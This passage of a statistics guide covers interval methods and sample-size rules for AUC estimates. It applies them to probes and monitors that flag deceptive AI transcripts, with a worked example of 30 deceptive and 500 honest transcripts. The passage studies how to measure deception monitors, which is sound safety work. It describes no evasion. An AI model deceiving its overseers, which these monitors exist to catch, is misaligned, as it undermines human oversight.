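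The practical difference between LeDell's method and DeLong's is the divisor, which matters when folds are small. With an AUC of 0.9, 20 examples per class and five folds, the average variance would correspond to a standard error of 0.051 under LeDell's method and 0.059 under DeLong's, compared with a true value of 0.055 for a fixed classifier. In both methods, a fold in which every pair is ranked correctly adds nothing to the variance.

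Neither calculation requires more training. Both treat the K probes from this run as fixed, so their intervals apply only to those probes. If the target is the training procedure, O'Connell and Speiser show that both methods omit the variance from retraining and its covariance with the variance from testing. The omitted terms can be negative, but they can also be large. In their simulation, those terms made up 45% of the leading part of the variance for the Brier score (the squared error of predicted probabilities). Omitting that much would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 85%.

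Cai and colleagues ran simulations that provide a check for the AUC itself. They trained logistic regressions on 80 of 90 examples, tested them on the other ten, and averaged the results over 400 random splits. The model had ten inputs in one setting and 1,000 in the other, where they added a lasso penalty, which sets most weights to zero. The last column of the table gives the Hanley–McNeil standard error for a fixed classifier tested on 45 examples per class.

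| Inputs | True average AUC | Actual standard deviation over 1,000 pools | Standard error for a fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.043 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.706 | 0.105 | 0.055 |

Retraining made almost no difference with ten inputs, but with 1,000 inputs the estimate varied nearly twice as much as the fixed-classifier formula implies. In that case, a nominal 95% interval from the formula would contain the procedure's true AUC only about 69% of the time. Probes also have far more inputs than examples, so they could have the same problem. It may be worse for the lasso than for a typical probe, because small changes in the data can change which inputs the lasso selects.

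More examples and a clearer signal reduce the gap. Cai and colleagues also used 91 measurements to predict deaths among 652 heart-attack patients, 62 of whom died. Their bootstrap, which includes retraining, gave an interval of 0.702 to 0.840 around an AUC of 0.771, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.700 to 0.842.

### Yousef's influence-function estimator

Yousef tried to avoid resampling the pool while still including the effect of training. The method uses an influence function, which measures how much an estimate would change if one example counted slightly more. For an AUC averaged over many random splits, this function has three parts. The first measures an example's effect when it is in the test set, much as in LeDell's method. The other two measure how giving the example more weight would change the probabilities of the different training sets.

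Yousef tested the estimator on simple classifiers with two or four inputs and 10, 20, 40 or 60 training examples per class, repeating the cross-validation 1,000 times for each dataset. The standard errors were consistently too small, especially in the smallest pools. The method needs many distinct training sets, which small pools can't provide. For example, with ten examples per class and ten folds, each held-out pair has only one possible training set, and the two extra parts add nothing.

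The simple fold calculations did better, which surprised Yousef. The best one divided the variance of the fold AUCs by K and averaged the result over all the repetitions. An estimate from only one set of folds is very noisy. Averaging reduces that noise but does not remove the bias from γ, which may have been small here because the classifiers had few inputs. Yousef couldn't explain why the fold calculations worked so well, so relying on them for a probe with thousands of inputs would be risky.

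### Nested cross-validation as an interval method

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani designed an interval for the final model, which is trained on all the data. They also call their method nested cross-validation, but it serves a different purpose from the nested procedure for choosing layers and penalties. It sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the remaining examples, and compares the resulting estimate with the average error on the held-out fold. The squared difference reflects both the error of the cross-validated estimate and the chance variation of the small held-out fold. The method calculates the chance variation, subtracts it, and averages the results over many folds and splits. This takes far more training runs than ordinary cross-validation.

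In the simulations by Cai and colleagues, the 95% intervals for the average absolute prediction error contained the fitted model's true error 91% of the time with ten inputs and 93.9% with 1,000. They contained the training procedure's average error 91.8% and 91.2% of the time, respectively.

The subtraction requires a measure that averages over separate examples, such as the error rate. The AUC averages over pairs that share examples, and Cai and colleagues note that the method does not apply to it directly. A team could still use the method for a probe's accuracy.

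### Bootstrapping the whole procedure

The most direct way to include retraining in the error bars is to resample the pool and repeat the entire cross-validation, but doing this with ordinary folds inflates the AUC. A sample drawn with replacement contains several copies of some examples, and ordinary folds can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. With 20 examples per class and five folds, about 56% of the held-out examples would have a copy in the training set. As with the duplicated transcripts, even activations without any signal would then produce AUCs of about 0.9.

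Cai and colleagues measured this leak in their linear regression with ten inputs, which has much less capacity to memorise than a probe. The naive bootstrap still made the prediction error look better by 0.8 standard deviations of the cross-validated estimate. They avoid the leak by splitting the original pool instead of the resampled one:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and record how many times it contains each example. This count is the example's weight, and it can be zero.
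2. Split the original pool into a training part and a test part, so that all copies of an example are on the same side.
3. Train the probe with the weights and compute a weighted AUC on the test part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for about 20 random splits and average the AUCs.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for about 400 bootstrap samples.
6. Take the variance of the 400 averages, and subtract the average variance between splits of the same sample divided by 20.
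7. The 95% interval is the ordinary cross-validated AUC plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the result.

Step 6 subtracts the split noise, so 20 splits per sample are enough. Cai and colleagues estimate that without this step, each sample would need 200 or more splits, raising the total from 8,000 training runs to at least 80,000. The team must also average its reported AUC over many splits, because the interval does not include split noise.

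This interval is for the average AUC of the training procedure. A bootstrap training set has only about 63% as many distinct examples as an ordinary one of the same size, which tends to make the interval too wide. Cai and colleagues partly compensate by enlarging the training portion, and they offer an optional reduction of the variance. For training sets of 40 to 80 examples, the intervals without this reduction contained the true AUC 94–97% of the time with ten inputs and 97–99% of the time with 1,000. With the reduction, coverage fell as low as 89.5%, so leaving it out suits a team that cares more about coverage than about a narrow interval.

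These results are encouraging, but it is still unclear how well the method works for probes. The simulations used pools of 90 examples, and coverage may be worse with 40. The mathematical argument for logistic regression also assumes that no boundary separates the two classes perfectly, but a probe on thousands of activation values can separate any small pool. The setting with 1,000 inputs does not meet the theory's conditions either, and the intervals still worked there. However, O'Connell and Speiser point out that the method relies on a model responding to reweighted examples much as it would to new ones. This is doubtful for a probe that fits every training example regardless of its weight.

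The 8,000 runs take little compute if each split needs only one logistic regression. If every run also chooses among 20 layers and ten penalties by five-fold cross-validation, the total rises to about eight million fits. Copies of the same example must stay together in those inner folds too, or the selection will favour layers that make memorisation easier.

Cai and colleagues offer a shorter version that uses 20 bootstrap samples and 50 splits of each. It needs 1,000 runs, or about a million with the inner choices. So few samples give an unreliable variance estimate, and coverage dropped to 90.5% with ten inputs and training sets of 80. They therefore resample the 20 sets of results to measure how much the variance estimate fluctuates, and widen the interval to match. This raised coverage to 98.2%. With ten inputs, it made the intervals 11–40% longer, depending on training set size.

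For safety datasets, the bootstrap should also draw positives and negatives separately, because otherwise a sample may contain very few examples of the rarer class. If examples come in clusters, the bootstrap should draw whole clusters, and each cluster should stay on one side of every cross-validation split.

### Choosing an interval

A team that can spare a separate test set should freeze the probe and apply DeLong's method to the test scores, on the logit scale if the AUC is high. The interval then applies to the probe the team will use and doesn't need to account for variation from retraining. But with only 20 examples per class, holding out half would halve the training data and leave ten test examples per class, which gives a standard error of 0.074 at an AUC of 0.9.

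For a small pool and a linear probe that is quick to train, the bootstrap of Cai and colleagues is the best of these methods, because it includes retraining and has been reasonably accurate for the AUC in simulations. Like the ordinary bootstrap, it doesn't give a useful error bar when the measured AUC is 1.

If each training run requires fine-tuning a language model, even 1,000 runs may be too many. LeDell's interval is then a reasonable fallback, as long as the team states that it applies only to the K models they trained. It could be much too narrow as an interval for the training procedure.

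When a paper reports only the mean and standard deviation of the AUC across folds, readers can get a rough standard error by putting the mean AUC and the total number of examples in each class into the Hanley–McNeil formula. This estimate leaves out the variation from retraining the classifier.

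## How many examples to require before reporting an AUC

Medical researchers' rule of thumb is to test a finished prediction model on at least 100 patients who had the event it predicts, such as a heart attack, and at least 100 who did not. Patients who had the event correspond to positives in a safety test. The rule is a sensible starting point, but the number of examples a team needs depends on the claim it wants to make, the likely AUC and how many of its examples are independent.

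### The evidence for 100 events

Vergouwe and colleagues proposed the rule in 2005, after working out how many patients a test needs to detect a given change in a model's performance. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, instead measured how close tests of various sizes come to the right answer. They used the records of over two million patients from British general practices and six published models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or diabetes. On the full records, the models' c-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for when events happen, was between 0.756 and 0.810.

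Collins and colleagues then drew 10,000 random samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 events to 1,000, with the same share of events as in the full records. With 50 events, the average c-index was already within 0.1% of the true value, so estimates from the smaller samples were mainly imprecise rather than biased. With 100 events, over 80% of the samples for one model gave a c-index within 5% (about 0.04) of the true value, and over 60% were within 2.5%. The Hanley–McNeil formula predicts 85% and 53% for these shares. The 95% confidence intervals reached acceptable coverage only as the number of events approached 200. Collins and colleagues therefore recommend at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

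Many published tests are much smaller. Collins and colleagues cite a score for predicting deaths after chest surgery. Other researchers tested it on 155 patients, eight of whom died, and reported a c-index of 0.95 with an interval from 0.91 to 0.99. The Hanley–McNeil formula on the logit scale gives a wider interval, from 0.67 to 0.99. Even if the score had ranked all eight patients who died above every survivor, that would guarantee only that the AUC is at least 0.69. Another study had a single event and reported a c-index of 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

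Researchers in other fields have suggested lower minimums. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) suggests roughly 50 examples per class, based on preliminary studies, and says the number depends heavily on the statistical significance required. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses thresholds of 150 and 40 examples in the smaller class. It bases them on an upper bound for the standard error of about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of that class, which gives 0.041 for 150 examples and 0.079 for 40. The bound treats the test as N independent pairs with an AUC of 0.5, where the results of single pairs vary most, so it is very cautious for a good classifier. With 150 examples per class and an AUC of 0.9, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is only 0.018.

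### Why a fixed number can be wrong

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, tested the rule with simulated patients. They varied how common the event was and how widely the predicted risks were spread, and simulated each setting 500 times. In one setting, half the patients had the event and the AUC was about 0.74. The table compares the average full width of the 95% intervals with the width from the Hanley–McNeil formula.

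| Events (with equally many non-events) | Width in the simulation | Width from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 700 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With 100 events, a model with a measured AUC of 0.74 could plausibly have a true AUC between 0.67 and 0.81. That may be precise enough to show that the model is useful, but not to choose between it and a similar model.

In other cases, fewer than 100 events are enough to estimate the AUC. Snell and colleagues planned a test of a model for diagnosing blood clots, with an AUC of about 0.82 and clots in 22% of patients. They needed only 85 events for a confidence interval 0.1 wide around the AUC. But they also wanted to check the model's calibration, or whether its predicted risks match the actual frequencies. To estimate one measure of this, the calibration slope, as precisely as they wanted, they needed 531 events.

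Palazón-Bru, Folgado-de la Rosa and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems*, also object to a universal minimum, but argue that it can be too high. They calculated that validating a score that predicts deaths in intensive care required 69 events. Their criterion was calibration, so this isn't evidence that 69 positives are enough for an AUC. The result also depended on how much miscalibration they would accept. Their loosest limit gave 42 events and their strictest gave 430, and they chose 69 after looking at the calibration plots.

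Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace the rule with a calculation. The researcher states the expected AUC, the share of events, the expected calibration and the distribution of predicted risks, then chooses how wide each confidence interval may be. Each interval gives a required sample size, and the largest is the minimum for the study. For a model that predicts which covid patients will deteriorate, they assumed an AUC of 0.77 and events in 43% of patients. Estimating the AUC with an interval 0.1 wide required 149 events, while estimating the calibration slope required 408.

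Calculating the number of examples needed is better than using a fixed rule because it makes the assumptions visible and lets others change them. Riley and colleagues suggest taking the expected AUC, corrected for overfitting, from the model's development study and repeating the calculation with values 0.05 higher and lower.

### Minimums for a cross-validated AUC

All of these studies tested finished models. *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, examined cross-validation instead. Minus used health records from about three million people to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, with 149 inputs and three learning methods. The training sets had between 5,000 and one million people and between 23 and 9,181 events. For each training set, Minus compared the AUC from ten-fold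 cross-validation with the final model's AUC on another million people.

The error depended on the number of events rather than on how rare they were. A training set with 460 events gave similar results whether it had 50,000 people or 100,000. With fewer than 200 events, the cross-validated AUC was off by more than 0.1 in many runs. With 184 or more, the average squared error was below 0.001, or a typical error of about 0.03 or less.

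The thesis also tested LeDell's interval, which treats the models trained in the folds as fixed. For random forests and ridge regression, the interval contained the final model's AUC less than 80% of the time in the settings with the fewest events. It did as well as bootstrap intervals only at about 184 events. Repeating the cross-validation ten times reduced the error when there were very few events but made little difference otherwise.

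Hanczar and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from simulations and gene-expression data in *Small-sample precision of ROC-related estimates* (2010). In small samples, estimated AUCs were often far from the true ones and only weakly correlated with them, so a high estimate was poor evidence that a classifier was better than average.

More test data cannot make up for a small training set if the claim is about the training procedure. *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025) varied the sizes of the training and test sets for classifiers that detect depression from speech. For the classifier that used the words people said, keeping the AUC within 2.5% of its mean took at least 1,000 test samples and 20,000 training samples. With small training sets, even 7,000 test samples were not enough, because the trained models differed too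 much from one another.

### What carries over to safety classifiers

The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the two classes, so it is calculated the same way in every field. If the examples are independent, a developer can apply medical results on the AUC of a finished model directly to safety classifiers.

The larger medical minimums, 408 or 531 events, are needed for calibration, so they apply only to safety classifiers whose scores are read as probabilities. For example, a developer might read a score of 0.2 as a 20% chance of deception. A monitor that sends the most suspicious 1% of transcripts to a reviewer uses only the ranking, so its developer can ignore these minimums.

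A safety test with 100 positives is also less informative than a medical study with 100 events. Patients are mostly separate cases, while 100 deceptive transcripts may come from five templates. The models that Collins and colleagues tested were fixed and had 7 to 13 main inputs, but a probe can have thousands of weights and is often retrained in every fold. Labels are also less reliable, because an intention to deceive is much harder to establish than a death. If a probe has a true AUC of 0.95 but one in ten of its "deceptive" test transcripts is really honest, its measured AUC will average only 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, however many transcripts the team collects.

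Safety papers also tend to report higher AUCs than the 0.56 to 0.82 in these medical studies. At higher AUCs, the formula requires fewer examples for a given margin, but the margin has to be smaller to be informative.

### Calculating the number

Suppose a team has a finished probe and a test set of 30 confirmed deceptive transcripts and 500 honest ones. It wants to report the AUC with a 95% interval of ±0.05. To find out how many examples that takes, the team can proceed as follows:

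1. State the claim, either as a margin of error or as an AUC that the probe has to beat.
2. Guess the AUC from a pilot or an earlier probe, and try a lower value too.
3. Solve the variance formula for the number of examples.
4. Multiply by the design effect if the examples come in clusters.
5. Multiply again if the AUC will come from cross-validation, because the probe is refitted in every fold.

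If both classes have n examples, the third step is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 ÷ margin)² × (Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)

For an expected AUC of 0.9, Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A² is 0.0508. With a margin of 0.05, n is about 39.2² × 0.0508 = 78.1, and the full formula gives 79. The table shows how many examples per class the full formula gives for other cases.

| Expected AUC | ±0.10 | ±0.05 | ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 53 | 208 | 1,297 |
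| 0.80 | 39 | 151 | 940 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 79 | 489 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 40 | 245 |

If the true AUC is 0.85 instead of 0.9, the team needs 117 examples per class. Even if the team guesses the AUC correctly, the interval will have the planned width only on average, so many tests will have wider intervals. Snell and colleagues mention the stricter option of choosing a sample size that keeps the interval narrow enough in 95% of simulated tests.

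The 500 honest transcripts help only a little. With that many negatives, the formula requires 68 positives instead of 79. The team has 30, which gives a standard error of 0.038 and a margin of about ±0.07. Even unlimited negatives would leave the standard error at 0.038.

### Why 40 per class is misleading at an AUC of 0.95

The table gives smaller sample sizes for better probes, but the same margin of error is much less informative for them. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 ranks 5% of pairs wrongly, so a margin of ±0.05 allows an error rate anywhere from 0% to 10%. At an AUC of 0.7, the same margin allows 25% to 35%. To know the better probe's error rate to within two percentage points, a team needs 245 examples per class.

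The symmetric interval is also unreliable when the AUC is this close to 1. With 40 examples per class, the logit interval for an AUC of 0.95 runs from 0.87 to 0.98, and even a perfect result would give a lower bound of only 0.93. Choosing the sample size on the assumption that the AUC will be 0.95 is also risky, because if the true AUC is 0.85, 40 examples per class give a margin of about ±0.09.

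### Showing that a probe beats a target

If the claim is that the AUC exceeds a threshold, such as 0.85, the team has to choose how often it would accept missing a real improvement. A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, which means a 5% chance of passing a probe whose AUC is only 0.85 and an 80% chance of passing one that is good enough.

If the true AUC is 0.90, the difference of 0.05 has to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.0201. That takes about 127 examples per class, assuming a symmetric interval. The logit interval is safer at this AUC because its lower limit is further from the estimate, but it requires about 180 examples per class.

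With the team's 30 positives and the logit interval, a probe with a true AUC of 0.90 would pass this test less than a third of the time. The highest threshold it would beat with 80% power is about 0.76.

These calculations compare one probe's AUC with a fixed number. To compare two probes, the team should score the same transcripts with both and use DeLong's paired method. The same unusual transcripts often affect both AUCs, so the estimate of their difference can be more precise than the estimate of either AUC.

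### Allowing for clusters and refitting

Suppose the team's 30 deceptive transcripts came from ten scenarios with three transcripts each, and the intra-cluster correlation is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 30 transcripts give about as much information as 15 independent ones. If the honest transcripts are independent, the standard error rises from 0.038 to 0.054. To get the ±0.05 it wanted, the team would need 136 deceptive transcripts at three per scenario, or 68 if each came from a different scenario. New scenarios are usually the better choice because they also test the probe on more varied cases.

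The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, so a team without pilot data should try several values, such as the 0.03 and 0.74 that Qiu found.

The allowance for refitting is harder to estimate. In the lasso simulation by Cai and colleagues, the standard deviation was 1.9 times the fixed-classifier value. Because the number of examples needed grows with the square of the standard error, that factor would raise the requirement from 79 examples per class to nearly 290. A typical probe may need a smaller allowance, and a pilot run of the whole-procedure bootstrap would give a better estimate than any general multiplier. A frozen probe tested on new examples needs no allowance for refitting.

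### What the team can report

Suppose the finished probe has a measured AUC of 0.90. If the 30 positives were independent, the 95% logit interval would run from 0.80 to 0.95. Because they come from only ten scenarios, it runs from 0.74 to 0.97. The team could fairly report "AUC 0.90 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.97; 30 deceptive transcripts from ten scenarios)" and add that the probe ranks these kinds of transcripts much better than chance.

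A report on a probe tested on 30 positive and 500 negative transcripts should not claim that the AUC is above 0.9, or that the probe is better than another team's probe with an AUC of 0.85. Even if the probe had ranked every positive above every negative, and all the transcripts were independent, the result would support a lower bound of only 0.90 on the AUC.

Medical journals already encourage authors to explain their sample sizes. The TRIPOD reporting guideline includes an item on how the sample size was determined, and Riley and colleagues recommend stating the assumed AUC and the target width of its confidence interval. A safety paper should give a few more details, which the table shows for this example.

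| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| AUC with a 95% interval and the method | 0.90 (0.74 to 0.97), logit scale, adjusted for scenarios |
| Examples and independent sources in each class | 30 positives from 10 scenarios, 500 negatives from 500 |
| What the AUC describes | One frozen probe, trained on other data |
| Number of layers, prompts and probes tried, and on which data | 20 layers, compared on the training data only |
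| Detection rate at a threshold fixed in advance, with counts | 12 of 30 detected, 5 false alarms in 500 |
| Result on data produced in another way | AUC on a second dataset, or "not tested" |
| Planned precision | ±0.05, which would have needed 136 positives |

The detection rate belongs next to the AUC because a developer can't work out from the AUC alone what share of alarms will be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives an example from violence prediction with an AUC of about 0.70. When half of the people assessed go on to be violent, about 70% of the "high-risk" flags are correct. With the same AUC, only about 10% of the flags are correct when 3% of people go on to be violent.

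In the team's test set, 12 of the 17 alarms (71%) were real. If only one transcript in 1,000 were deceptive in actual use, the same detection rate of 40% and false positive rate of 1% would mean that only about 4% of alarms were real. Both rates are also uncertain, with intervals of 25% to 58% for the detection rate and 0.3% to 2.3% for the false positive rate if the transcripts are treated as independent.

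If the team had instead cross-validated the probe on these 530 transcripts, the report should also give the number of folds, how they were combined, the number of random splits, and whether each scenario stayed in one fold. The interval should come from bootstrapping the whole procedure, and a permutation test should repeat any choices that used the labels.

### When there are no more positives

Often a team can't collect more positives, because the 30 transcripts are all the confirmed cases that exist. Riley and colleagues then recommend reversing the calculation to find the interval expected from the available data. The team can do this before running any probe. If the interval is too wide for the decision, the test can't settle the question, and it is better to know that before seeing a high AUC.

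The team can then choose a claim that 30 positives can support. It may be enough to show that the probe is better than chance or a simple baseline such as transcript length. For a probe that only ranks transcripts for human review, a lower limit of 0.75 might be good enough.

If the probe still needs training, the team should consider using most of the positives for testing, since a handful can be enough to train on. With 10 positives for training, and 20 positives and 250 honest transcripts for testing, an AUC of 0.90 would have a logit interval from 0.77 to 0.96 if the transcripts were independent. This isn't much wider than the interval from 0.80 to 0.95 when all 30 positives are used for testing, and it describes a probe the team can use. Transcripts from the same scenario should all go in either the training set or the test set.

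Artificial positives, such as transcripts from a model that was told to lie, can add useful information if the paper reports them separately. Mixing 300 of them with the 30 real ones would give a narrow interval around an AUC that mostly measures detection of instructed lying. Riley and colleagues suggest combining data from several studies or institutions, and AI developers could do the same by sharing confirmed cases. A paper that combines cases this way should report results for each source as well as for all of them together, since a probe may work on one source and fail on another.

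With so few positives, the team can also read and describe every one that the probe ranked low. Four misses from the same scenario suggest a specific weakness that the AUC alone would not show. As new cases turn up, the team can add them to the test set without changing the probe. The team should decide in advance when to report again, because waiting for a good result would inflate the reported AUC.

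### Guidance by size of the smaller class

The bands below are a judgement based on the formula and studies above, not an established standard. The margins apply to a finished classifier tested on independent examples, with equal class sizes.

| Examples in the smaller class | 95% margin at AUC 0.7 | 95% margin at AUC 0.9 | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Over ±0.16 | Over ±0.10 | Treat as a pilot. List the individual results and leave the AUC out of the headline. |
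| 20 to 50 | ±0.16 to ±0.10 | ±0.10 to ±0.06 | Report the AUC only with its interval and counts. Claim a signal, but don't rank similar probes. |
| 50 to 100 | ±0.10 to ±0.07 | ±0.06 to ±0.04 | Headline the AUC with its interval. Claim only large differences between probes. |
| Above 100 | Under ±0.07 | Under ±0.04 | Headline the AUC, and calculate the number needed for any finer claim. |

The count should be the effective number of independent examples. The team's 30 transcripts would fall in the second band if each came from a different scenario, but they come from only ten scenarios, so they count as about 15 and fall in the first. The team's AUC of 0.90 therefore belongs in the results section, with the interval from 0.74 to 0.97, rather than in the abstract.

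A cross-validated AUC from a probe with thousands of inputs should go at least one band lower, unless a bootstrap of the whole procedure shows that refitting adds little uncertainty.
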